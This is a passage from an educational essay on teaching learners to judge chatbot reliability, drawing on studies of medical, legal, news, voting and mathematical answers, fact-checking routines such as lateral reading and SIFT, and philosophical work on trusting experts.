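That last gap is tiny, and the models are old. The researchers also calculated the scores using a program trained to predict people's expectations. Each participant had seen only one earlier answer, whereas a regular user sees hundreds, so the ranking is no guide to today's products. The reason for the reversal is still worth teaching, because a stronger model gives its users more successes to generalise from. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, similarly warn that tools that will attempt anything can create "an illusion of universal competence".

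Learners can observe the effect in themselves. The teacher shows them a chatbot's correct answer to a hard mathematics problem, and they write down how likely the same chatbot is to correctly name the polling place nearest the school. The teacher then asks the chatbot where that polling place is.

### The jagged frontier

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, gave this unevenness its best-known name. It involved 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, such as thinking up new products, consultants with GPT-4 worked about 25% faster and produced better work. On a business problem that the researchers chose because it was beyond the model, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

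The "frontier" is the line between what a model can and can't do, and it is jagged because tasks that look equally hard to a person may lie on opposite sides of it. These professionals were doing familiar work, yet many of them still relied on the model for tasks it couldn't do.

GPT-4 is several generations out of date, and current models can do much that it couldn't. The experiment is useful as history, but a teacher shouldn't present its tasks as things AI gets wrong. AI's abilities are still uneven, as GPT-6 Astra's poor results on mushrooms show, and the best model may differ from one subject to the next.

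A layperson can recognise some of the causes of this unevenness. Models do better on facts that many pages repeat, so they are more likely to get Einstein's birthday right than a local councillor's. They have trouble with facts that are new or apply only in one place, and they can't take account of something the user hasn't mentioned. They tend to be strongest on tasks where a program can catch the mistakes.

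### Medicine and what the user leaves out

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a person should consider. The researchers then gave the scenarios to 1,298 adults in the UK. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge.

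When given the whole scenario on their own, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group was about as good at choosing a response, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models.

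In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because users hadn't told them enough. Of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, 16 began with an incomplete description. In seven of those, the user mentioned further symptoms later.

People then had trouble choosing among the suggestions. Only 34.0% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, and the participants' final lists were hardly better, at 38.7%. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. When two people sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

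The participants weren't ill, and a person in real pain might describe it more fully. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond with better questions. The models were also a source of error, since they chose the wrong response nearly half the time even with all the facts.

Still, the trial is a strong reason to be careful with headlines about AI passing medical exams. In several cases a model scored above 80% on exam questions about the conditions in a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using it gave correct answers. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results were only weakly related to those of real people. A learner who wants to know whether a medical chatbot will help should look for a test in which ordinary people used it.

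### Law and the invented citation

A court filing normally cites earlier cases, and a language model can invent a case complete with names, dates and quotations. In *Mata v. Avianca*, which a New York court decided in 2023, two lawyers relied on at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the court and the other side questioned the decisions, the lawyers submitted what they presented as copies. ChatGPT had generated those as well, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of such incidents. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

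By 23 November 2026, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, had found 2,334 cases involving hallucinated material in legal filings, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). With a few exceptions, he includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

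The figure is a count, so it can't show how often legal answers are wrong. Nobody knows how many people used AI for a filing without trouble, or how many invented cases judges missed. Charlotin doesn't think there are that many, all things considered.

Benjamin Sobel, Brandon Liu and Sunoo Park searched millions of filings from 2015 to 2025 for invented cases. In their abstract, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026), they report no spike in invalid citations. This is only partly reassuring, because one explanation they offer is that people also cite cases badly, and a steady rate of human error could hide a modest number of invented cases.

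Charlotin's numbers are also falling. He logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he credits most of the decline to better models and tools. (The fourth quarter stood at 117 with more than five weeks to go.)

That improvement concerns the error that is easiest to catch, since anyone can look up a case in a court database and see whether it exists. It is much harder to notice that a real case doesn't support the argument, or that the argument damages the person making it, which is the kind of mistake Hicks puts at the other end of the range. Paying for a specialist tool doesn't remove the problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 study in which legal research systems that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. If models keep inventing fewer cases, laypeople may be unable to detect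 a larger share of the errors that remain.

### News and recent events

Developers train a model on text collected up to a certain date, so it depends on web search for anything later. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025) describes a test of how well this works. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC organised it with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity common news questions, such as whether Donald Trump could run for a third term. Journalists reviewed about 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written them, according to the German broadcaster DW (2025).

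The most quoted result is that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 31% had serious problems with sources, such as a missing or misleading attribution, and 20% had major problems with accuracy. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing.

Telling learners that "45% of answers were wrong" misinforms them, because the figure includes answers with missing attributions, which may be true even though readers can't easily check them. Broadcasters also have some interest in finding fault with products that compete for their audience. The EBU and BBC report improvement since an earlier BBC study but caution that the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

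A later test had the same problem with its headline. In May 2026, Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported on a study in which Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots. Answers about elections failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection" 90% of the time, but nearly 36% had at least one factual error. Since Forum AI used different questions and standards from the earlier test, the rise from 20% to 36% doesn't mean that chatbots got worse.

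People may learn a good deal from answers that contain mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, found that people who looked up political issues with a chatbot gained about as much knowledge as people who used a search engine. An answer can explain a dispute well but get one date wrong. That error hardly matters to someone who wants the gist, but anyone who plans to repeat the date should look it up.

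### Voting and local rules

McQue (2026) reported for the US broadcaster NPR in November that 14% of the answers seven chatbots gave about voting logistics were wrong or outdated (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The figure comes from a study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The researchers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions to match what voters ask. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, adds that 5.9% of the answers were misleading enough that a voter who followed them might turn up on the wrong date, overlook a requirement or act too late.

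Voting in the United States is a hard subject for chatbots because the rules differ between states and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next, as ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) explains. There may be only a page or two about any one place's rules.

For the Washington Post article *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) asked six chatbots for guides to the ballot at addresses in every US county, and analysed more than 3,000 of them. In 48% of cases the chatbot didn't say which congressional district the address was in, and 22% of the guides that named a district got it wrong. For an address in Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT took the wrong district from a small website with AI-generated content, whose owner described himself as "just a guy with a laptop".

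One researcher pointed out to the Post that districts and candidates don't change from day to day. A chatbot can therefore get a fact wrong just because the fact is local, even if it has been settled for months.

Gardner reports that in the nonprofit's results, the choice of chatbot made more difference than the choice of question. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that part of the test used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been off. The nonprofit told NPR that it had found comparable results on the ordinary website. Whichever account is right, a good experience with one chatbot is a poor reason to trust another, even on the same subject.

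Chatbots don't reliably lead people to the official source, even though it is usually easy to reach. The States United Democracy Center (2026) studied nearly 1,000 chatbot answers and found that fewer than half directed voters to their state's election website.

### Mathematics and the proof checker

AI is now very good at mathematics. In November 2026, an AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. Scott Aaronson, one of the two computer scientists it is named after, announced the result in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026). He could be confident in the proof because the program Lean had certified it and human experts had gone through it and understood it.

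Lean is a proof checker. A person or a model writes the proof in a formal language, one small step at a time, and Lean accepts a step only if it follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms or from something already proved. A proof with a gap therefore fails, and the quality of the writing has no effect on the result. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture they had in mind, but that takes far less work than checking the proof.

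Fluent text alone doesn't show that a claim is correct, even when it comes from a very strong model. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by one of its models and withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported that month. Three out of 722 is a very good record, but an ordinary reader could not have picked out those three.

When answers can be checked quickly and reliably, developers can train a model by having it attempt huge numbers of problems and rewarding the attempts that pass. Users can then apply the same kind of check to the finished answer. Programmers can check computer code by running it, though a test catches only the mistakes it was designed to look for. No program, however, can automatically check whether a patient would have been better off staying at home.

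A list of subjects that marks mathematics safe and medicine dangerous would soon be out of date. It would also be too coarse, because tasks within a subject differ. In Bean and colleagues' trial, the same models, given the same scenarios, identified the condition correctly far more often than they recommended the right action. In law, a reader can find out in a minute that a cited case doesn't exist, but it may take an expert to recognize that a citation is misleading.

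Learners should instead ask what checks the answer. A proof may be checked in Lean, and a legal citation is checked against a court database. If the only support for an answer is the chatbot's statement that it has double-checked, the learner has no evidence that anything was checked.

### Sorting requests with four questions

Learners can practise this by sorting requests before they see any answers. For each request they ask:

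1. Is it about something recent or local?
2. Does the right answer depend on facts about me?
3. Can I check the answer cheaply?
4. What would a mistake cost?

They work alone first, because the disagreements are the useful part. A class might sort these four requests as follows:

| Request | Recent or local? | Depends on me? | Cheap to check? | Cost of a mistake | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
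| A recipe for lentil soup | No | Only if I have an allergy | Yes, by reading it through and tasting | A poor dinner | Use the answer |
| Whether I can take two medicines together | Rarely | Yes: doses, illnesses, other medicines | Not alone, but a pharmacist can | Possibly serious harm | Ask the pharmacist |
| Where I vote | Yes, both | Yes: my address | Yes, on the official website | Possibly my vote | Go straight to the website |
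| A spreadsheet formula | No | Only on how my sheet is laid out | Yes, on rows where I know the result | Depends on the sheet | Test it, then use it |

The medicine question deserves the most discussion. Many web pages describe common drug interactions, so a chatbot may give a correct general answer. But that answer may be unsafe for someone who doesn't think to mention a kidney problem or a herbal remedy. Telling learners to "give the chatbot all the relevant facts" doesn't solve this, because they may not know which facts are relevant, whereas a pharmacist knows and will ask about them.

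Looking up a polling place on the official website takes no longer than asking a chatbot, so there is no reason to ask the chatbot first.

Older learners can use rough numbers to decide whether to check an answer. If *q* is the chance of a harmful mistake, *C* the harm it would do and *k* the effort of a check that would catch it, both measured here in time, checking is worthwhile when *qC* is greater than *k*. Suppose a misleading answer about voting wastes an hour. At the 5.9% rate that Gardner reports, skipping the check loses about three and a half minutes on average, while looking at the official website takes perhaps one. For the soup, a 5% chance of ruining a dinner that took 40 minutes to make amounts to an average loss of two minutes, so it isn't worth spending five comparing recipes. For the medicines, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of three days in hospital amounts to more than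 four minutes, about as long as a call to the pharmacist, and that leaves out any pain or danger.

Once the class has agreed on its decisions, the teacher changes one detail of each request. The soup recipe becomes one for bottling beans at home, where a mistake can cause botulism. The learner now asks how ibuprofen works instead of whether to take it with something else. The voting question becomes what a polling place is, and the spreadsheet formula now calculates the wages of 200 people. The subjects are the same, but the recipe and the formula now need much more care, and the ibuprofen and voting questions need much less.

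## Teaching habits of checking

Sorting requests shows learners which answers to check, but not how to check them. Washington state's advice is that students should "critically evaluate" what a language model produces. An opinion piece in Education Week (2024) compares this to telling learner drivers to be cautious without teaching them to signal and check their blind spots. Learners need steps they can follow:

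1. Pick the claim that matters.
2. Find the source of the claim.
3. Confirm that the source exists.
4. Confirm that the source supports the claim.
5. See whether independent sources agree.

### Checking an invented 27%

In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Sam Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude in April 2026 to summarise a research paper he had written with a colleague, Kirsten Jack. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%, but Illingworth and Jack hadn't studied memory.

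An author can spot such a mistake at once. But suppose a schoolteacher gets the same summary and wants to quote it in a funding application for a poetry club.

The teacher starts with the 27% figure, because the application will depend on it, rather than with whatever looks suspicious. Hal Abelson, a professor at MIT, tells students to question anything that "sounds fishy", but Education Week objects that students are in school because they don't yet know much, so they are badly placed to notice. An exact figure may even make them less wary. Illingworth remarks that a number like 27% makes a sentence feel checked.

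Finding the source is easy here because the summary is of a named paper. For an ordinary answer, the teacher can ask the chatbot for a title, author, year and link, and for the exact sentence that supports the claim. Illingworth uses a similar prompt and also asks the model to mark anything it can't source as unverified. The teacher still needs to open the source and check it, since a model can invent both the source and the sentence it quotes.

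A search for the title, *Rhyme and reason*, shows that the paper exists and that the journal *Climate Risk Management* published it in 2018. The summary gave the year as 2019. The mismatch is a reason to look more closely, but it proves little, because papers often appear online in one year and in print the next. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* would have discovered their invented cases at this step, but the teacher would still put the 27% in the application if the check ended here.

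The next step is to search the paper itself for "27", which turns up no such result. The teacher should also read the study's methods. The researchers ran poetry workshops with two community groups, one for people with mental health needs and one for refugees and people seeking asylum, and analysed the poems to learn what participants knew and thought about environmental change. Nobody took a memory test, so the study could not have measured an improvement in memory.

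The paper therefore doesn't support the claim, but poetry might still help memory, and the teacher can look for a study that tested this. A blog post that repeats the 27% from the same summary adds no evidence. If the teacher finds a study, the application should cite it and use its figure. Otherwise, the application must leave the sentence out.

Learners should practise the fourth step most. Illingworth finds that invented references have almost stopped appearing, but that summaries still overstate real papers, for instance by reporting a correlation as a cause. Illingworth cites a 2025 comparison of 4,900 AI summaries with the original texts, in which most of the ten models generalised more broadly than the texts did. The Claude models were an exception, although the invented 27% figure came from Claude.

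### Lateral reading and SIFT

A search for independent sources often leads to websites the learner has never heard of. Lateral reading is a quick way to judge them. Stanford researchers developed lessons in it after recording how professional fact-checkers, history professors and undergraduates judged unfamiliar sites. Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021) explain in *Lateral reading* that the professors and students tended to read down the page, think about the prose and click on links within the site. The fact-checkers left the site almost immediately and opened new tabs to find out who was behind it, and they were faster and more accurate.

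Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy specialist, turned similar advice into a routine called SIFT:

- **Stop** before believing or sharing something, and ask whether you know the source.
- **Investigate the source**, using what others have written about it.
- **Find better coverage** of the same claim from a source you have reason to trust.
- **Trace** claims, quotations and pictures to their original context.

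SIFT works best on a post or a web page, which usually has an owner with a reputation. A chatbot's answer combines material from many places, and looking up the chatbot's maker won't show whether a particular sentence is true. Learners therefore have to trace the claim first, then investigate the source they find. Teachers can use ready-made material for this, such as Mah's 60-minute Stanford lesson, *How do I fact-check AI search results?*

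A lesson in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) shows why it is worth looking beyond a web page when judging it. The teacher first judges the Against Malaria Foundation's website without leaving it. Its plain design, ".com" address and prominent requests for donations might make students suspicious. Groups of students then search elsewhere and find that the foundation is a well-respected charity. The class repeats the exercise with a social media post by a doctor with more than 280,000 followers. Outside sources show that the US Food and Drug Administration has warned the doctor three times about illegal claims for products. The two examples work well together because students who only become more suspicious will misjudge the charity.

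### What the classroom trials found

Wineburg and colleagues tested six of these lessons in the six high schools of an urban district in the American Midwest. They randomly chose three schools to teach the lessons in a compulsory government course over three months, while the other three taught the course as usual. They compared 271 students who had the lessons with 228 who didn't, and all of the students judged online sources in tests before and after.

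*A 'Good News' Story* (Sawchuk, 2020), an early report, said that students who had the lessons gained about two and a half points on a 14-point scale, while the others gained just over half a point. That is a large difference for about six hours of teaching. But students who had doubled their scores still earned only half the available points, according to *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews, 2022).

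The trial had only six schools, and random assignment among so few can easily leave one group with better teachers or keener students, although the researchers paired similar schools. They were also testing their own curriculum, with money from Google's charitable arm. Sawchuk mentions preliminary evidence that Black students and students who didn't speak English at home improved less than their classmates.

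Breakstone and colleagues added four modules of similar material, each about an hour long, to an online nutrition course. One test question asked 87 students whether a website that disputed the scientific consensus on climate change was trustworthy, and told them they could search the internet. Before the modules, three students looked at another source. Afterwards 67 did, but only 36 of them raised sound doubts about the site. The other 31 either trusted it or rejected it for an irrelevant reason. There was no comparison group, so the modules may not explain all of the improvement. But the test covered social and political issues, so practice with nutrition websites is unlikely to be the only thing that helped.

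Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*, found the same gap between searching and reaching the right conclusion. The team, which included Caulfield, tested a forerunner of SIFT. Four instructors each taught the routine to some of their civics classes and not to others, which gave 136 trained and 94 untrained students. The problems included both accurate and false material. Depending on the problem, between 14% and 44% of the trained students read laterally and judged the material correctly, compared with at most 1.2% of the untrained students. On average, a trained student did both on about one problem in four. The final test came only a couple of weeks after the last lessons, so it provides little evidence about whether the habit lasts.

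These trials used websites and social media posts, so they are only indirect evidence about chatbot answers. They suggest that a few hours of teaching can get most students to leave the page, but that many will need more practice in using what they find. An hour-long course should therefore teach one routine and repeat it. After a pilot with 441 students, Wineburg and colleagues similarly revised their lessons to teach fewer strategies more thoroughly.

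### When searching makes people more wrong

People who are told only to search may end up believing more false claims. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged popular news articles. The experiments used professional fact-checkers' judgments of the same articles as the correct answers.

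In the first experiment, encouraging people to search raised the share who rated a false or misleading article as true by 5.7 percentage points, from about 30% (a relative increase of 19%, the figure some accounts give). In the second, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. After searching, 17.6% of those who had correctly rated a false article as false or misleading changed their answer to "true", while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated it as true corrected themselves. The effect was about as large when new participants judged the same articles months later, and when the articles were about COVID-19.

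The fifth experiment suggests an explanation. A browser extension recorded the Google results people saw, and 38% of those checking a false article saw at least one unreliable news site, compared with 15% of those checking a true one. Compared with people who hadn't searched, belief in false articles was higher among searchers who saw a substantial share of unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones.

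Search results depended a lot on what people typed. When they pasted in the headline or address of a false article, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable site, against 21% of other searches. One article warned of an "engineered famine", a phrase that reliable news outlets are unlikely to use. Of the searches containing that phrase, 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of the searches for "famine" without "engineered" did. Researchers use the term "data void" for search terms that return plenty of pages but hardly any good ones. Unreliable outlets also reuse each other's stories, so five pages that seem to agree may all come from one source.

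The results have limits. People who saw poor search results may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their beliefs, and they tended to have lower digital literacy. The fact-checkers often disagreed with one another. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the articles with a clear verdict, the effect was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant in two of the four studies they re-examined. But searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, by 7.2 points in the first experiment and 15 in the fifth.

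*COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* found the opposite effect on false claims. Its 104 participants watched misleading videos, searched for information, and then rated the videos less credible than they had before. Their ratings were already low before searching, so they may have searched with more suspicion than Aslett and colleagues' participants did.

Aslett and colleagues gave people little guidance on how to search, so their findings aren't evidence against lateral reading. But the findings do show why a course must teach more than "look it up". Learners should search in neutral words rather than paste in the chatbot's sentence. The teacher with the poetry club should search for "poetry memory experiment", because a search for "poetry boosts memory by 27%" will mainly return pages that repeat the claim, if it returns anything. Learners should also look through the results before they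 click, and ask where each page got its information.

### What counts as an independent check

A check is independent if whatever caused a mistake in the answer is unlikely to cause the same mistake in the check. Opening the poetry paper is an independent check on the summary because the paper existed before the summary did.

Asking the same chatbot again can expose a guess, as it did with the three birthdays, but matching answers are weak evidence that the answer is correct. HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026) reports that ChatGPT also gave different answers when researchers repeatedly asked it the same question about a scientific claim.

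Asking a different company's chatbot is somewhat better, but developers train their models on much of the same text, and the models may find the same web pages when they search. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, give the example of asking which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in a mirror. Their answer is bottlenose dolphins, in a 2001 study. A 2006 study of Asian elephants became more famous, and several sources wrongly describe it as the first, which misleads chatbots, so three of them could easily all answer "elephants". People can also plant errors on purpose. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) cites evidence that Russian propaganda has appeared in the answers of Western AI systems.

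Agreement between two models is weaker evidence when they share mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 64% of the questions and both are wrong on 4%, so when they agree they are right 94% of the time (64 out of 68). Now suppose the second model repeats three-quarters of the first one's mistakes. Both are right on 75% of the questions and both are wrong on 15%, so when they agree they are right only 83% of the time, which is hardly better than one model alone. Disagreement is still informative, because each model is wrong on half of the questions where they differ, and a learner who sees two different answers knows to look further.

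Yazan and colleagues nevertheless found that people who consulted more AI sources gave more correct answers. They asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions and showed them a chatbot's answers, three right and three wrong. Participants could question the chatbot, search the web or use any other AI tool, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Visits to other chatbots and AI search summaries predicted higher accuracy, but visits to ordinary websites did not.

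This is weaker evidence for checking with a second chatbot than it sounds. When the first chatbot was wrong, which is when a check is most needed, the link between using more AI sources and accuracy was small and not statistically significant. The link was clearer when the first chatbot was right, so the other AI tools may mostly have reassured people about correct answers. People who generally used more AI sources were more accurate, but a given person did no better on the questions where they used more than usual, so heavy users of AI tools may just be better at this kind of question.

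The questions probably put ordinary web search at a disadvantage. Yazan and colleagues wrote most of them so that sources would conflict, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the misleading answer that appeared most often in the search results. Anyone who looked for a second page that agreed with the chatbot had a good chance of finding one.

A second chatbot is therefore a reasonable way to find doubtful answers and sources to open, but it shouldn't be the last step when a mistake would be serious. Regular use may also weaken people's ability to judge claims on their own. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) followed 67 people who judged news items over a month and discussed them with an AI system. They were 21% more accurate on average when using the AI, but by the fourth week their accuracy on new items without it had fallen by 15.3%.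 The study is small, but it is a good reason to have learners do some checks without a chatbot.

### Why some people always check and others never do

Many people seem to decide whether to check before they see the question. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, 82 of the 199 participants opened at least one non-AI website for every question, and 63 never opened one. Only 54 did so for some questions and not others. Yet 115 wrote afterwards that they checked when they had a reason to, most often because an answer sounded wrong. Many people are probably less selective than they think, although some of the 115 may have checked with another AI tool instead.

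The chatbot's accuracy made no measurable difference to who checked its answers. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult other sources. Telling a whole class to "check more" is therefore poor advice for students who already check everything and may need to learn when they can stop.

A chatbot's manner can also make people less careful. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. The assistant gave them false information, and those who got the more conversational version found the information more credible. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer, according to McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*.

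Liao and Sundar also randomly gave people one of four designs: no way to verify the answer, a small icon warning that it might be wrong, a button they could click to verify it, or a button they had to click before going on. The icon alone didn't lower trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of the people who could choose whether to click did so.

People who clicked may have been more sceptical to begin with, so their lower trust doesn't show that clicking made them sceptical. Someone who already doubted that ginger beats chemotherapy had more reason to click, and would have trusted the answer less even without a button. Knor, Reiss and colleagues, in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, found in an experiment with 1,417 Germans that people were more likely to choose to verify an answer if they already doubted it. The group that had to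 click provides better evidence of clicking's effect, because its members were assigned at random. If trust fell across that whole group, the participants' own choice to click can't explain the fall. But every answer in the experiment was false, so it can't show whether people who verify a true answer go on trusting it.

Warnings and links don't seem to create a habit of checking on their own. In Knor and colleagues' experiment, neither a disclaimer nor cited sources made people more likely to verify an answer, and highly credible sources made them less likely to. Press Gazette's *Unreliable AI answers are good enough for most users of platforms* reports that only 26% of ChatGPT users say they would click on at least one link to a media outlet in an answer.

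People who check only when they feel doubt will miss answers that are false but convincing. Tying the check to something they are about to do works better, as in "Before I repeat a number, I open its source" or "Before I take it, pay for it or sign it, I check". Learners can write one such sentence for a decision they expect to make that week.

### What a check is worth

Illingworth estimates that it takes about two minutes to open a source and check a figure, and perhaps ten to read around it. People object that this cancels out the time the tool saved. Illingworth replies by asking whether your reputation isn't worth that time. This is a good reason to check a figure in a published article, but not every sentence a chatbot writes.

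The objection is right that nobody has time to check everything. Yazan and colleagues cite a finding that 88% of the utterances in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking.

The rule for the soup and the polling place was to check when the chance of a mistake (*q*) times the harm (*C*) is greater than the effort of checking (*k*). This assumes that the check catches every mistake. If it catches only a share *d* of mistakes, it is worth doing when *q* × *d* × *C* is greater than *k*.

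Suppose the chatbot saves the teacher an hour on the poetry club application, and the draft contains 25 factual statements. Each has a 4% chance of being wrong, and a two-minute check catches 80% of mistakes. These numbers are invented, apart from the two minutes. For 22 of the statements, a mistake would take five minutes to correct later. Checking one of them saves 0.04 × 0.8 × 5 = 0.16 minutes on average, so it isn't worth the two minutes. The application depends on the other three, and a mistake in any of them would waste ten hours' work. Checking one of those saves about 0.04 × 0.8 × 600 = 19 minutes on average.

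| What the teacher checks | Minutes spent checking | Average minutes lost to remaining mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 76 | 76 |
| All 25 statements | 50 | 15 | 65 |
| The three main claims | 6 | 19 | 25 |

A teacher who checks either nothing or everything loses more time, on average, than the hour the chatbot saved. Checking only the three main claims leaves the teacher about 35 minutes ahead. Better models will change these numbers more slowly than one might expect. A two-minute check on a main claim would remain worthwhile until the chance of a mistake fell to about 0.4%, a tenth of the figure used here.

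By the same rule, a careless search is worse than none, even if it takes no time, when it is more likely to turn a correct judgement into a wrong one than the reverse, as in Aslett and colleagues' second experiment. Learners with only a minute should open the original source rather than read search results.

When a proper check takes as long as doing the task without a chatbot, the learner should skip the chatbot, as with the polling place, unless it can help by finding sources. Illingworth has found useful work this way that would otherwise have gone unread. Some claims are beyond a learner's ability to check, so the only sensible step is to ask someone who can.

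## Teaching people to notice when they cannot judge the advice

Learners have to notice that they can't judge an answer before they can take the question to someone more qualified. A chatbot's explanation makes this harder, because understanding an explanation feels much like being able to judge it. Someone who reads three clear paragraphs about a tax rule may feel able to say whether the explanation is correct, but they would feel the same if the rule didn't exist.

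### Why a novice can't test an expert directly

Philosophers worried about this problem long before chatbots. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether one person can test another's claim to be a doctor. Hardwig (1985) answers in *Epistemic Dependence* that a layperson can catch only the more obvious quacks. To confirm a suspicion about a plausible doctor, a patient would generally have to know what doctors know.

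A layperson may be unable to do the research, tell whether someone else did it well, or even understand the result. Hardwig believes relativity is correct but can't read the mathematics that supports it, and suspects no amount of study would help. Experts have the same problem outside their own specialty. One physics paper from 1983 had 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how a given number in it came about.

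A layperson can still have good reason to believe an expert if they have good reason to think the expert's belief is well supported. This works only if the chain of trust ends with someone who has the evidence. Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself. A patient who reads up on an illness and diagnoses it themselves is relying on a cruder inquiry than the doctor's.

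Teaching learners to notice when they can't judge a chatbot's answer conflicts with the usual advice to think critically about everything it writes. If learners can't tell good reasons from bad ones in a subject, studying the chatbot's reasons more closely won't help much. They should ask instead what reason they have to rely on the chatbot for that question.

### Which evidence works on a language model

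In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He discusses five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records. Each can help a novice judge human experts, but most are much weaker when the adviser is a language model.

A novice can still rely on an argument if they can check every step. A chatbot may suggest digging up the mushroom to look for a volva, which anyone can do. Statements that only an expert can assess are harder. For these, Goldman suggests watching how the two experts argue. If one answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, the first probably knows more. A quick, smooth reply is a less reliable sign, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can produce one too. From a language model, it is almost no evidence of knowledge,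 since the model replies smoothly to nearly everything and can usually defend the opposite view just as well.

Agreement helps only if the second expert is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. The expert's acceptance then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by four. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show that a second expert's agreement multiplies them again, by this ratio:

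P(second agrees | first accepts, claim true) / P(second agrees | first accepts, claim false)

If the second expert is equally reliable and reached the view independently, their ratio is also four, and the two ratios multiply to 16. But a follower who repeats the first expert's opinion nine times in ten, whether or not it is true, has a ratio of 0.9/0.9, or one, and so adds no evidence.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea but argues that Goldman's principle isn't true in general. It does seem to have exceptions. If people chose whom to follow by looking at who had been right before, the size of an expert's following is some evidence for a novice. Two chatbots trained on much of the same text are less independent than two separate experts but more independent than a leader and a follower, and a learner can't tell how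 independent they are.

General-purpose chatbots mostly lack credentials. A medical licence shows that other doctors examined the holder and were satisfied, and the holder can lose it. A chatbot's closest equivalent is an exam score, but the British trial with invented symptoms showed that such scores are a poor guide to whether ordinary users will get the right answer.

Interests are easier for a novice to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A chatbot's developer also has interests, such as keeping users happy enough to return. But these are usually the same whichever answer the chatbot gives, so knowing about them rarely helps anyone identify false answers.

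Track records may be a novice's best evidence, according to Goldman. A novice can judge some of an expert's past answers because they become easy to check later. Few people today could predict whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who knows nothing about air conditioning can also see that the machine works again after a repair. A long run of such successes is unlikely to be luck, particularly when there were thousands of possible answers.

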